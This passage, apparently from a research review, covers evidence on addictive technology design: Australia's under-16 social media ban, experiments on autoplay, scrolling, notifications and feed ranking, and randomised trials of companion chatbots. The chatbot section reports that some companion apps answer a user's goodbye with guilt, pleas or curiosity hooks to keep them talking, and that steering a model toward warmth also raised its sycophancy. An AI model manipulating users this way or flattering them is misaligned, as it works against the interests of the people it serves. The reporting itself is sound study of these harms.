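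Allcott and colleagues report that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 SD, about 40% more than the improvement individuals got from quitting Facebook in 2020. One would expect the larger figure if a platform does some of its harm by changing social life for everyone, including people who don't use it. But the comparison spans 15 years and involves students in one case and adults of all ages in the other, so it is only suggestive.

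Facebook had no news feed at the time, so the harm to those students didn't come from software choosing posts to keep them scrolling. They may have compared themselves with classmates who seemed to have better lives, which people can do by browsing profiles. A ranked feed could make such comparisons more frequent, but the college study can't show whether it does.

### Laws that restrict children's use

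A law can in principle free a whole class of children at once, if they obey it. China limits how long minors may play online games. David Zendle and colleagues examined records of play and found no credible fall in heavy play after the limits came in. The records covered one segment of the games industry, so heavy play may have fallen elsewhere.

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, is tracking the results over two years and has surveyed more than 4,000 people, according to The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that three months after the ban began, the share of children with an account had fallen from 52% to 42%, with significant drops on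 YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok.

Actual use changed much less. More than eight in ten teenagers were still on social media, and most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often in March as they had before the ban, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). Parents also knew less about what their children were doing, which could make it harder to notice a child in trouble. Nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest, and AI chatbot use hadn't changed significantly, according to Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026).

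Other surveys from around six months after the ban gave similar results. One found that 85% of children were still using social media (Cornell, *New study finds 85% of kids are still using social media*, 2026), and a commercial survey found that 78% were (AdNews, *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban*, 2026). In the commercial survey, some children had moved to YouTube Kids and Discord. Only 31% had ever been given a face-scanning age check, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. Children may hide use that they know is forbidden, so the true figures could be higher.

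iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the Australian government defended the ban by comparing it to a minimum drinking age. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since many teenagers break drinking laws too, and younger children who have never had an account may comply more than teenagers who had to give one up. But use has changed so little that the ban has hardly tested whether children would be better off with less social media. If their mental health doesn't improve, weak enforcement could explain it.

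The ban could still change what children see. Many evidently watch without an account of their own, and a platform usually has less data for choosing the next video when the viewer hasn't logged in. A child might then spend as much time watching as before, but on a less personalised feed.

Restrictions at school are easier to enforce because teachers can see the phones. By May 2026, at least 37 American states had laws or policies restricting students' phone use, and Allcott and colleagues cite several studies in which such restrictions improved well-being, academic results or both. A school rule covers all pupils at once, which avoids singling out one child, and it does not limit their phone use in the evening.

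### What these studies leave unknown about design

Deactivating Instagram removes the ranked feed, notifications, adverts and posts from friends and family all at once. If a user feels better afterwards, losing any of these could be the reason, and the benefit of losing one may hide the harm of losing another. The same problem affects the phone block, the college rollout and the Australian ban. The American deactivation and time-limit trials also date from 2018 and 2020, before short video feeds had spread to most platforms, and included only adults.

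Even a feature that increases use may be harmless. Allcott and colleagues propose calling a feature addictive if people use it when it is there but would choose in advance to be without it. Better recommendations might make someone want to set aside more time for videos tomorrow, while autoplay might make her want to set a limit. Both would raise watch time, so a company couldn't tell them apart with its usual tests. To distinguish them, researchers could adapt the limit experiment by letting people switch off autoplay from the following day, then counting how many do so and how many would pay to keep that option.

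## Experiments that change one feature of a feed

Quitting a platform removes all its features at once, so researchers who want to know whether one feature keeps people there have to change that feature while people are still using the platform.

*A taxonomy of technology design features that promote potentially addictive online behaviours*, by Flayelle, Brevers and colleagues, reviews features that might weaken people's control over their use of technology. Its evidence on social media and streaming comes mostly from theory and interviews. The table gives the proposed mechanism for six common features and the most informative evidence on each.

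| Feature | How it might prolong use | Most informative evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | The next video starts unless the viewer stops it, so carrying on takes no decision | Half of 76 Netflix viewers switched it off for 10–17 days and watched 21 fewer minutes a day than the rest |
| Infinite scroll | New posts load before the user reaches the end | Researchers disabled it along with similar features, and distraction fell by 21% |
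| Notifications | Alerts arrive at unpredictable times and prompt people to check | People who got their alerts in three daily batches unlocked their phones less and felt more in control |
| Like counts | Approval from others is an unpredictable reward | Interviews, which can't isolate the effect |
| Personalised ranking | The posts most likely to hold each user come first | Facebook and Instagram users spent less time there after researchers gave them a chronological feed |
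| No stopping points | Nothing prompts the user to decide whether to go on | Researchers interrupted people after 15 minutes of scrolling, and a plain pop-up stopped them fastest |

These experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Time spent includes minutes of use and the number of times people open an app, both of which software can log. Felt control is people's sense that they use the app as they intend. Wellbeing covers mood, stress and satisfaction with life. Someone whose autoplay is turned off might watch one fewer episode each night without feeling more in control or being happier.

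### Switching off autoplay

When a Netflix episode ends, the next one starts after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) recruited 76 Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week and told a random half to switch autoplay off. A browser extension checked that they complied. Afterwards, the participants used their legal right to request their viewing records from Netflix and passed them on, so the researchers got accurate logs without the company's help.

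People without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day than the control group, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. Before the study, participants had averaged about 50 minutes a day and 56 minutes a session. Without autoplay, people took about 24 seconds longer between episodes. The time between sessions didn't change significantly, which suggests they came back as often but stopped sooner.

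Daily viewing rose in both groups during the study, perhaps because taking part made people think about Netflix more. It rose less in the group without autoplay, so the 21 minutes reflect a smaller increase rather than a drop. The result for session length is clearer, because sessions got shorter in that group and stayed about the same length in the other.

Some of the drop in viewing time may also have been time when nobody was watching. Several participants used Netflix to fall asleep, and the logs don't show whether a participant was awake. The sample was small. The researchers estimated the role of chance from how much each group's average had varied across 164 overlapping periods before the study, and this method may make the result look more certain than it is.

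At the start, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. After the study, about half of those who had lost autoplay planned to turn it back on, mostly because it was convenient, and about a third planned to leave it off. One participant had begun to notice how many episodes they watched, because they now had to reach for the remote to start each one. Autoplay may meet Allcott and colleagues' definition of an addictive feature for the third who preferred to be without it, though some of the others planned to restore it only because they were used to it. The researchers didn't measure wellbeing.

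Autoplay may reduce users' sense of control more on other platforms than on Netflix. In *Don't Let Netflix Drive the Bus*, Schaffner, Stefanescu and colleagues (2023) note that YouTube's autoplay left users feeling less in control of their time. The difference may be because Netflix usually plays the next episode of a series the viewer has chosen, whereas YouTube often picks something new.

### Interrupting the scroll

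Infinite scroll is harder to test because few people can switch it off. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues that disabled several attention-capturing features, including infinite scroll, and reduced distraction by 21%. Disabling any of those features could have caused the reduction.

Meinhardt and colleagues ran a week-long experiment with 104 people who scrolled through TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. Once someone had scrolled for 15 minutes, an Android app did one of three things at random: it showed a pop-up suggesting a break, made the video gradually harder to see, or made the phone vibrate more and more. The last two built up over about three and a half minutes.

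The pop-up stopped people fastest, but those who ignored it at first soon rated it poorly. Ratings of the fading picture held up for longer. Impulsive people responded best to the pop-up, while the type of interruption made little difference to people with low impulsivity. All three groups of sessions included an interruption, so the experiment can't show how much infinite scroll adds to use. A direct test would give some users a feed that stopped every 20 posts until they pressed a button.

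*Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026) compared three five-second interruptions shown after every 20 YouTube Shorts: a live image of the viewer's own face, a black screen and a selfie taken earlier. The group shown the earlier selfie watched the fewest videos, so that version would look best if only the number of videos were measured. But it also scored lowest on self-efficacy, which is roughly people's confidence that they can manage their own behaviour, and on willingness to use it again.

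### Batching notifications

Notifications can bring people back. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) reanalyses a week-long Netflix test on about 2,000 members, in which push messages, such as a reminder that a show was out, strongly increased engagement. Netflix measured engagement by whether a member had played a video for a meaningful length of time that day, so the result doesn't show whether members were glad to get the messages.

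In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues looked at the other two outcomes. They tracked 237 smartphone owners in India for a normal week. For the next two weeks, an app delivered people's notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9am, 3pm and 9pm) or never. Participants could still open any app to look for messages.

Three batches a day worked best. On average, people in that group unlocked their phones 37 times, compared with 57 in the control group. They rated their control over their phones at 4.65 out of 7, compared with 3.79, and reported better mood, less stress and better concentration. But they were no less likely to say they had used their phones more than they wanted to, and their scores for phone addiction and depression didn't change significantly. The app didn't reliably record total use, so they may have spent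 just as long on their phones in fewer visits.

People who received no notifications felt no more in control than the control group and were about 0.56 SD more anxious. They worried about missing something important. A company that silenced every alert could therefore leave its users worse off, at least while their friends still expected quick replies.

The improvements in mood and control were about half a standard deviation, far larger than the effect of quitting Facebook. But the groups were small, and the researchers tested nearly 30 outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the apparent benefits could be due to chance. The app also delayed all notifications, including messages from friends and family, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the alerts that companies send to raise engagement.

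### A pause before the app opens

The app one sec makes people wait before they can open a distracting app. By default it shows a breathing exercise for six seconds, then asks whether they still want to open the app. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, Grüning and colleagues tracked 280 users for six weeks. Users abandoned 36% of their attempts to open an app after the pause, and by the end they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Together these changes cut actual openings by 57%. Participants also said they were more satisfied with their use.

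The decline is relative to people's own first week, so some of it may reflect unusually heavy use that week. But an online experiment with 500 people also tested the app's features separately. The option to back out reduced viewing most, and the delay helped too, but a message asking people to think about what they were doing had no effect.

Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, analysed records from 1,039 people who had used one sec for an average of 13 weeks. More than 80% of the attempts it interrupted were to open social media. Over time, people tried to open these apps less often, but they became less likely to abandon an attempt when interrupted.

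That second trend has two plausible explanations. People may have stopped opening apps absent-mindedly, so that the remaining visits were ones they wanted to make, or they may have got used to the wait. One participant said that most openings now had a purpose, and another said that the delay had become just a step on the way to Instagram. The study had no control group, everyone in it had chosen to install the app, and the app's developer was one of the researchers.

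Wellspent, another app, shows a full-screen prompt when users reach a limit they have set. In a randomised trial summarised in *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, it reduced the time people spent on their most troublesome social media apps. Their scores for problematic smartphone use improved, but there was no significant change in their scores for problematic social media use or self-efficacy, their sense of being able to manage their use.

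Some people turn their screens grey instead, on the theory that colour makes icons and videos more tempting. If they then use their phones less, this doesn't show that the design of any particular feed was responsible, because the setting also makes maps and family photographs duller. The effect of simple settings may also fade. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* reports that when an experiment used the iPhone's built-in features as gentle nudges, old patterns of use began to return after a few days.

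Added obstacles help people who want to cut down, but their effect is indirect evidence about what caused the overuse, because an obstacle can reduce use whether or not the product was designed to make people want more.

### Changing the recommendations

Two small experiments on video recommendations had opposite results. For *WatchLens* (2026), researchers built a video site and changed only the recommendations beside a video, keeping the home feed, catalogue and layout constant. Every participant tried both versions. When the software recommended similar videos, sessions were longer by every measure, and total watch time increased most. This is unusually clean evidence that a recommendation rule can prolong a session.

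*SwitchTube* (2026) describes an app that let people watch YouTube with or without recommendations. To the researchers' surprise, people spent more time in the version without recommendations, starting fewer videos but watching each for longer. They may have searched for videos they wanted to see, in which case the extra time was a good sign. Participants typically spent 87 minutes a day on YouTube on their phones, so the app probably accounted for only a fraction of their viewing, and recommendations could still have kept them watching elsewhere.

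On social media, the simplest alternative to engagement ranking is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Guess and colleagues gave one to Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 American election, and those users spent less time on both platforms. Their political attitudes didn't measurably change, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The experiment is strong evidence that engagement ranking increases use, but people also leave a feed sooner when it's less interesting, so we can't tell whether they would have regretted or enjoyed the extra time.

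Milli and colleagues came closer to separating the two in their experiment on Twitter. Users didn't prefer the political tweets that the software picked for them, which is direct evidence of a gap between what it selected and what people said they wanted. Stray and colleagues add that those tweets left readers angry or sad. But people judged individual tweets, so the experiment can't show how they would have felt after a month with a different ranking, or whether they would have used Twitter less.

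Stray and colleagues ran a much longer experiment, randomly assigning 9,386 Americans to one of five new ranking systems or a control group for six months around the 2024 election. A browser extension intercepted posts on Facebook, X and Reddit before they reached the screen. Depending on the group, it moved constructive posts up, moved insulting posts down, replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties or to challenge stereotypes, or added reliable news.

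Across the five systems, daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.03 SD. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, and users reported slightly fewer positive experiences. These results suggest that companies could make a feed a little less divisive with almost no loss of engagement, but they give less reason to expect that a better ranking would make people happier.

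However, the experiment didn't remove engagement optimisation. The extension worked mainly on the top 30 to 50 items that each platform had already selected, and it had no effect on phone apps, where participants could still scroll through the usual feed. Four of the five ranking systems aimed to reduce political hostility, and the fifth aimed to improve knowledge of the news. A ranking designed to help people stop scrolling when they meant to might affect their wellbeing differently.

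### Why outsiders run so few of these tests

Companies can test features on a scale that outsiders can't match. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses a Netflix experiment from early 2025 that covered 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days, more than 100,000 times as many people as the autoplay experiment. One group kept the recommendation system as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix made during the experiment. Even an experiment of this size can't show which improvement mattered unless the company also tests each one separately.

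Outsiders usually can't change a platform's feed or see its data. Flayelle and colleagues write that companies gather vast amounts of information about their users that researchers can't see. The public learns about some of the companies' internal tests only through lawsuits.

Researchers can use a browser extension to hide, reorder or insert posts on a person's screen without the platform's permission, and to record what the person sees. Stray and colleagues collected 196 million items this way. But researchers can't use an extension to see a platform's ranking weights, and they can study only people willing to install it. In Stray and colleagues' study, 17,095 people installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey.

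This kind of experiment also changes the feed for one person while everyone else's stays the same. If a whole platform stopped rewarding angry posts, people might write fewer of them. Stray and colleagues therefore expect their rankings to reduce polarisation more if a platform adopted them for everyone.

Another weakness is that the trials were short. The autoplay experiment lasted 10 to 17 days and the scrolling experiment only a week, but users take about three months to adjust to changes on a platform, according to research cited by Stray and colleagues. In Allcott and colleagues' model of habit, a reduction in use also grows over time as the habit weakens. If autoplay works similarly, a two-week trial would capture mainly the immediate effect.

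But a short trial can also exaggerate the benefit, because people notice a new obstacle more in the first week than in the tenth. Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues note in *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025) that users become desensitised to prompts that interrupt their scrolling. Removing a feature may have more lasting effects than adding a prompt, because users have nothing new to get used to, but testing this would take a long experiment.

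### Widely blamed, thinly tested

Researchers posing as a teenager searched 17 very large online platforms for features that prolong use, and found 583 examples of 63 designs. *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) reports that social media platforms used twice as many as the others. The count shows how common these features are, but not how much effect they have.

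Infinite scroll is probably the most prominent feature that critics blame with little evidence. The closest test of it removed other features at the same time. The case against like counts, read receipts and posts that disappear after a day depends heavily on interviews. In the research that Flayelle and colleagues review, users said that read receipts pressured them to answer quickly and that disappearing posts made them afraid of missing something. These accounts are believable, but they can't show how much less people would use an app without the feature. Separately, like counts may sway people's judgement by showing them what others approve of.

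Critics often compare likes and notifications to slot machines, which keep people playing by paying out unpredictably. Flayelle and colleagues knew of no formal analysis of such reward schedules outside gambling. The experiment by Fitz and colleagues gives reason to doubt that unpredictability is the main problem with notifications. People who received notifications in predictable hourly batches felt less interrupted than those whose alerts arrived at random, but the two groups otherwise barely differed. Only the group with three batches a day clearly benefited, so the number of interruptions may matter more than their timing.

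## Randomised trials of chatbots

Researchers can vary a chatbot's design more cleanly than a social media feed's. Anyone with access to a language model can build a chatbot, give it a personality and assign people to talk to it, whereas outsiders can rarely change how Facebook ranks posts. The trials have lasted from a few minutes to six weeks, and results were much more favourable to chatbots in the short trials than in most of the long ones.

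### Relief within minutes

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after 15 minutes of one activity. Loneliness fell by about 7 points among people who talked to a friendly chatbot, and by about the same among those who talked to a stranger. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and people who sat doing nothing became 5 points lonelier. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to a stranger.

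The same team ran a larger experiment, with 1,381 people, to test which qualities of the chatbot helped reduce loneliness. Everyone talked to GPT-4, but the researchers gave it different instructions for different groups. As a caring companion it reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, and as an efficient, unemotional assistant by 2.1. When it was limited to helping with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar, loneliness didn't change. People felt far more heard by the companion, and this explained more of its advantage than its apparent competence did.

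In a week-long experiment, 314 people talked to the companion for 15 minutes a day and felt about 6 points less lonely after each day's chat than before it. But loneliness fell at least as fast over the week in a control group that only answered the questions. The chatbot seems to have given people the same relief every day without making them less lonely by the end of the week than they would have been anyway.

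### A dial for warmth

The most informative long trial comes from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested what they call relationship-seeking AI, a model that shows personality and emotion, shares things about itself and signals investment in the user. They could make the same chatbot more or less relationship-seeking in small steps and compare the levels, as a drug trial compares doses.

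They did this with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one of those layers to push the replies in a chosen direction:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is what the model has computed at that layer, $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ is the dose. Kirk and colleagues trained $v$ on thousands of pairs of replies, where one reply in each pair was relationship-seeking and the other was not. They applied it to Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings anyone can modify, at doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaves as usual. If a user describes a bad day at work, the chatbot might say at +1 that it has been worrying about them, and at −1 it might list three ways to handle a difficult manager.

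The researchers steered the chatbot rather than instructing it to be warm or cold, because users can persuade a chatbot to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for the opposite style halfway through a conversation, instructed chatbots shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered ones shifted by less than 0.25. In a preliminary study of 297 people, higher doses of steering made the chatbot come across as more relationship-seeking, with little loss of coherence.

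The model also became more sycophantic as it became warmer. In tests over a slightly wider range of doses, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of a chatbot that acts like a friend from that of a sycophantic one.

For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 British adults whose mix of age, sex and ethnicity matched the census. They randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic (personal and emotional, or government policy), and a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions a month later. The researchers randomised doses in this second study too, but not whether people had one conversation or twenty, so comparisons between the two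 studies are weaker evidence than comparisons between doses.

### Liking it less and missing it more

The table compares people who had the two positive doses with people who had the two negative ones.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first conversation | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful | No significant difference |
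| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6 points |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

People gradually found the warm chatbots less engaging and the cold ones more engaging, so the gap between them narrowed. Sadness at the end of the week rose in every group over the month, slightly faster among people using the warm chatbots. Kirk and colleagues conclude that how much people wanted to use the chatbots diverged from how much they liked them, as can happen in addiction.

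That interpretation is plausible but goes a little beyond the measurements. Sadness at the end of a conversation is closer to attachment than to craving, and most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. Everyone had the same short daily session, so the trial couldn't show whether anyone would have struggled to stop. The stronger evidence of wanting is that a month with a warm chatbot made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single conversation had no detectable effect on this a month later.

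The researchers also tested whether people would act on their attachment by letting them choose, at the end, to leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot. Forty-four per cent stayed, and they had reported much more sadness at parting than those who left. But on average people were no more likely to say goodbye to a warm chatbot than to a cold one, partly because many stayed for the coldest version.

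Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, a dose of 0.5. People liked the chatbot less at the full dose, perhaps because its claims to have feelings or a past seemed creepy. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as Llama at a dose of 0.28, roughly halfway between Llama's usual behaviour and the most attractive setting.

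On first impressions, the warm chatbot led the colder one by 11 points, but most of that lead disappeared within a month. Kirk and colleagues argue that developers who train models on ratings of single conversations will overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. The warm chatbot was still 4 points ahead after twenty conversations, however, so a longer test alone would not lead a company that cared about engagement to choose the colder version.

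That choice would be hard to justify on health grounds either way. The measure of emotional health combined questions about depression, anxiety and general well-being, while the measure of social health covered loneliness and contact with others. The results suggest that any average effect on emotional health is unlikely to be larger than about 0.05 SD in either direction. Warm chatbots improved people's mood straight after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month.

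The topic of conversation made a small difference. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed policy. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, which suggests that the emotional conversations did no direct harm and that the policy discussions may have helped. This explanation is tentative because the comparison with people who talked only once was not randomised.

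### What "number needed to harm" means here

Averages can hide a minority who react badly. Kirk and colleagues therefore fitted two trend lines for each participant, one for how much they liked the chatbot and one for how sad they were when the week's conversations ended:

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

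The researchers treat the 23% who liked the chatbot less but missed it more as showing early signs of dependency. To measure how much a warm chatbot added to this risk, they used the number needed to harm, a figure from epidemiology:

$$\text{number needed to harm} = \frac{1}{\text{risk with exposure} - \text{risk without it}}$$

If 3% of people who take a drug get a rash and 1% of people who don't take it get one, the difference is 2 percentage points and the number needed to harm is 50, meaning that for every 50 people who take the drug, one gets a rash who otherwise wouldn't have.

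The number was 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones, a difference of about 4 percentage points (roughly 25% against 21%). It fell to 11 (roughly 27% against 18%) for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one. Companion apps usually combine warmth with emotional conversation, so the second comparison is closer to how people use them.

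The 23% is not a rate of addiction, because the profile is not a diagnosis. It requires only that liking trends down and sadness trends up, by any amount. A woman whose liking slipped from 80 to 78 while her sadness rose from 5 to 8 could fit it, even if she had never lost sleep or tried and failed to stop. About a fifth of the people with cold chatbots also fitted the profile, and few would call them dependent on a chatbot that avoided befriending them. The trial gives good evidence that warmth moves some people in a worrying direction, but it didn't follow them long enough to show how many end up with problematic use.

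### Voice, text and the minutes people chose

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

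The March 2025 preprint reported that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed, but these advantages faded with heavy use. In a later abstract, Fang and colleagues reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

The preprint's method may partly explain the change. It compared voice and text users who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, but the type of chatbot affected how long people spent. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who used ChatGPT for six minutes a day was therefore a fairly heavy user in the text group but about average in the engaging voice group. Matching users on time compares different kinds of people, which undoes some of the benefit of randomisation.

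Both versions report that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. Although the trial was randomised, this correlation does not show that heavy use caused the harm. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how many minutes to spend beyond the required five.

Someone who became lonely after a break-up in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT for longer as a result, and adjusting for loneliness at the start wouldn't have corrected for that. To find out whether the extra time did harm, the researchers would have had to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty.

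The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare different ways of using ChatGPT but can't show whether using it is better than not using it. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

### Compared with word games, a diary and a stranger

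Other trials included a comparison group that did not use a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

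The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 SD, a threshold several times the size of the effect of quitting Facebook. Replika users did feel more need for company and someone to talk to after one week and after two, but the difference had gone by the end of the third. The chatbot may have made them want more conversation or left them unsatisfied, and the question they answered can't be used to tell which.

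Among participants who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players had kept playing for at least a few days, while 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. This suggests that companion chatbots don't addict everyone who tries them. But the participants hadn't gone looking for a companion, so the result is weak evidence about people who download Replika because they are lonely.

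Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia ran a trial with 296 first-term students, a group more likely to need company. They randomly assigned the students to text a supportive chatbot called Sam, text another first-year student they didn't know, or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who had texted a person were less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by around 9%.

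The chatbot, Sam, improved the students' mood compared with journaling, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But two weeks of its sympathetic messages reduced loneliness no more than writing a sentence in a diary. Li suggests that people also need to give support, which they can't do with a chatbot. A simpler possibility is that a stranger at the same university can become a friend. The researchers detected no harm from the chatbot.

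*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did report benefits from a longer trial, which gave some of 486 American students access to Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as going for a walk or complimenting someone. Over six weeks, loneliness fell slightly faster among students with the app than among those on a waiting list. By the end, positive feelings were 0.33 SD higher in the app group. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

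There are reasons to discount these results a little. Students on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from the app's users expecting to feel better. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, Julian De Freitas, advises it and owns shares. Still, the app differs from a typical companion in ways that could matter, since the researchers asked students to use it only twice a week and it encourages them to connect with other people.

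### Guilt and hooks at goodbye

Some companion chatbots try to stop people leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps and classified the replies. A manipulative reply might make the user feel guilty, hint at something they would miss, ignore the goodbye or describe grabbing them by the arm.

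PolyBuzz and Talkie gave such replies to more than half of the goodbyes, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. These five apps averaged 37%. The sixth, Flourish, gave none. De Freitas's stake in Flourish is a reason for someone else to repeat the comparison, though it doesn't cast much doubt on the figures for the other apps.

Two experiments then tested whether the replies work. In one, 1,161 adults chatted with a purpose-built companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep talking. In the other, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

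| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| A plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
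| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

Every manipulative reply kept people talking longer than the neutral one. The hint worked by making them curious, and some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back. Many people answered out of politeness. They didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves, and in a sample of those who kept talking, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

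This is the clearest evidence from the chatbot trials that a design choice can prolong use without giving people more of what they enjoy. It also shows that fear of losing customers may not always restrain companies. The replies that used guilt or grabbing put people off, but the hint kept them talking longest and made them no more likely to say they would quit. A company that tested all six replies would have a commercial reason to keep the hint.

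The harm, however, was small. The largest average increase was about 80 seconds, in a single conversation that the researchers had paid people to have. The experiments don't show whether such replies lead people to come back more often or neglect other things. The audit also can't establish what the companies intended. Users write many of the characters on apps such as Character.AI, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may beg people to stay even if no engineer planned it. A company could still find and remove such replies, since Flourish shows that a chatbot can let people leave.

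### Why the short and long trials disagree

A chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone's life less lonely. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after a conversation, while the longer trials mostly asked about their lives in general. The longer trials also set a higher standard when they compared the chatbot with another worthwhile activity, since a conversation with a fellow student is harder to beat than sitting alone for 15 minutes.

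Chatbots could also harm a few people without having a detectable average effect over weeks. If one user in 23 became half a standard deviation unhappier and nobody else changed, average well-being would fall by only 0.02 SD, too little for even Kirk and colleagues' trial to detect. A few isolated people could also be benefiting a great deal. Folk and Dunn's surveys linked social use of chatbots to later isolation on one measure but not another, and they cannot show how common either group is.

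The people most at risk are largely missing from the trials. Guingrich and Graziano found no sign that psychologically vulnerable participants felt a greater effect on their relationships, but only 31 of their Replika users were in that group. Kirk and colleagues recruited adults from the general population. *I am here for you* (2025) studied which kind of chatbot teenagers prefer. Those who preferred a friend-like chatbot had higher anxiety scores than those who preferred one that was open about being a machine (51 against 45), and they tended to have worse relationships with family and friends. The study can't show how months of using either chatbot would affect them, but it suggests that the teenagers most drawn to a relationship-seeking design are those already struggling.

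The main trials also used models that were old by late 2026, namely GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Cachia and colleagues published in 2026 but ran their trial in autumn 2024. A newer model that is better at conversation might relieve loneliness for longer, or take longer to become boring. It would be hard to justify assigning lonely teenagers to a chatbot to see whether they become dependent on it. But researchers could recruit people who already use a companion chatbot every day and randomly give half of them a less warm version that doesn't try to keep them talking when they say goodbye. After six months, they could compare how the two groups sleep and how often they see their friends.

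## Studies of dulled emotion

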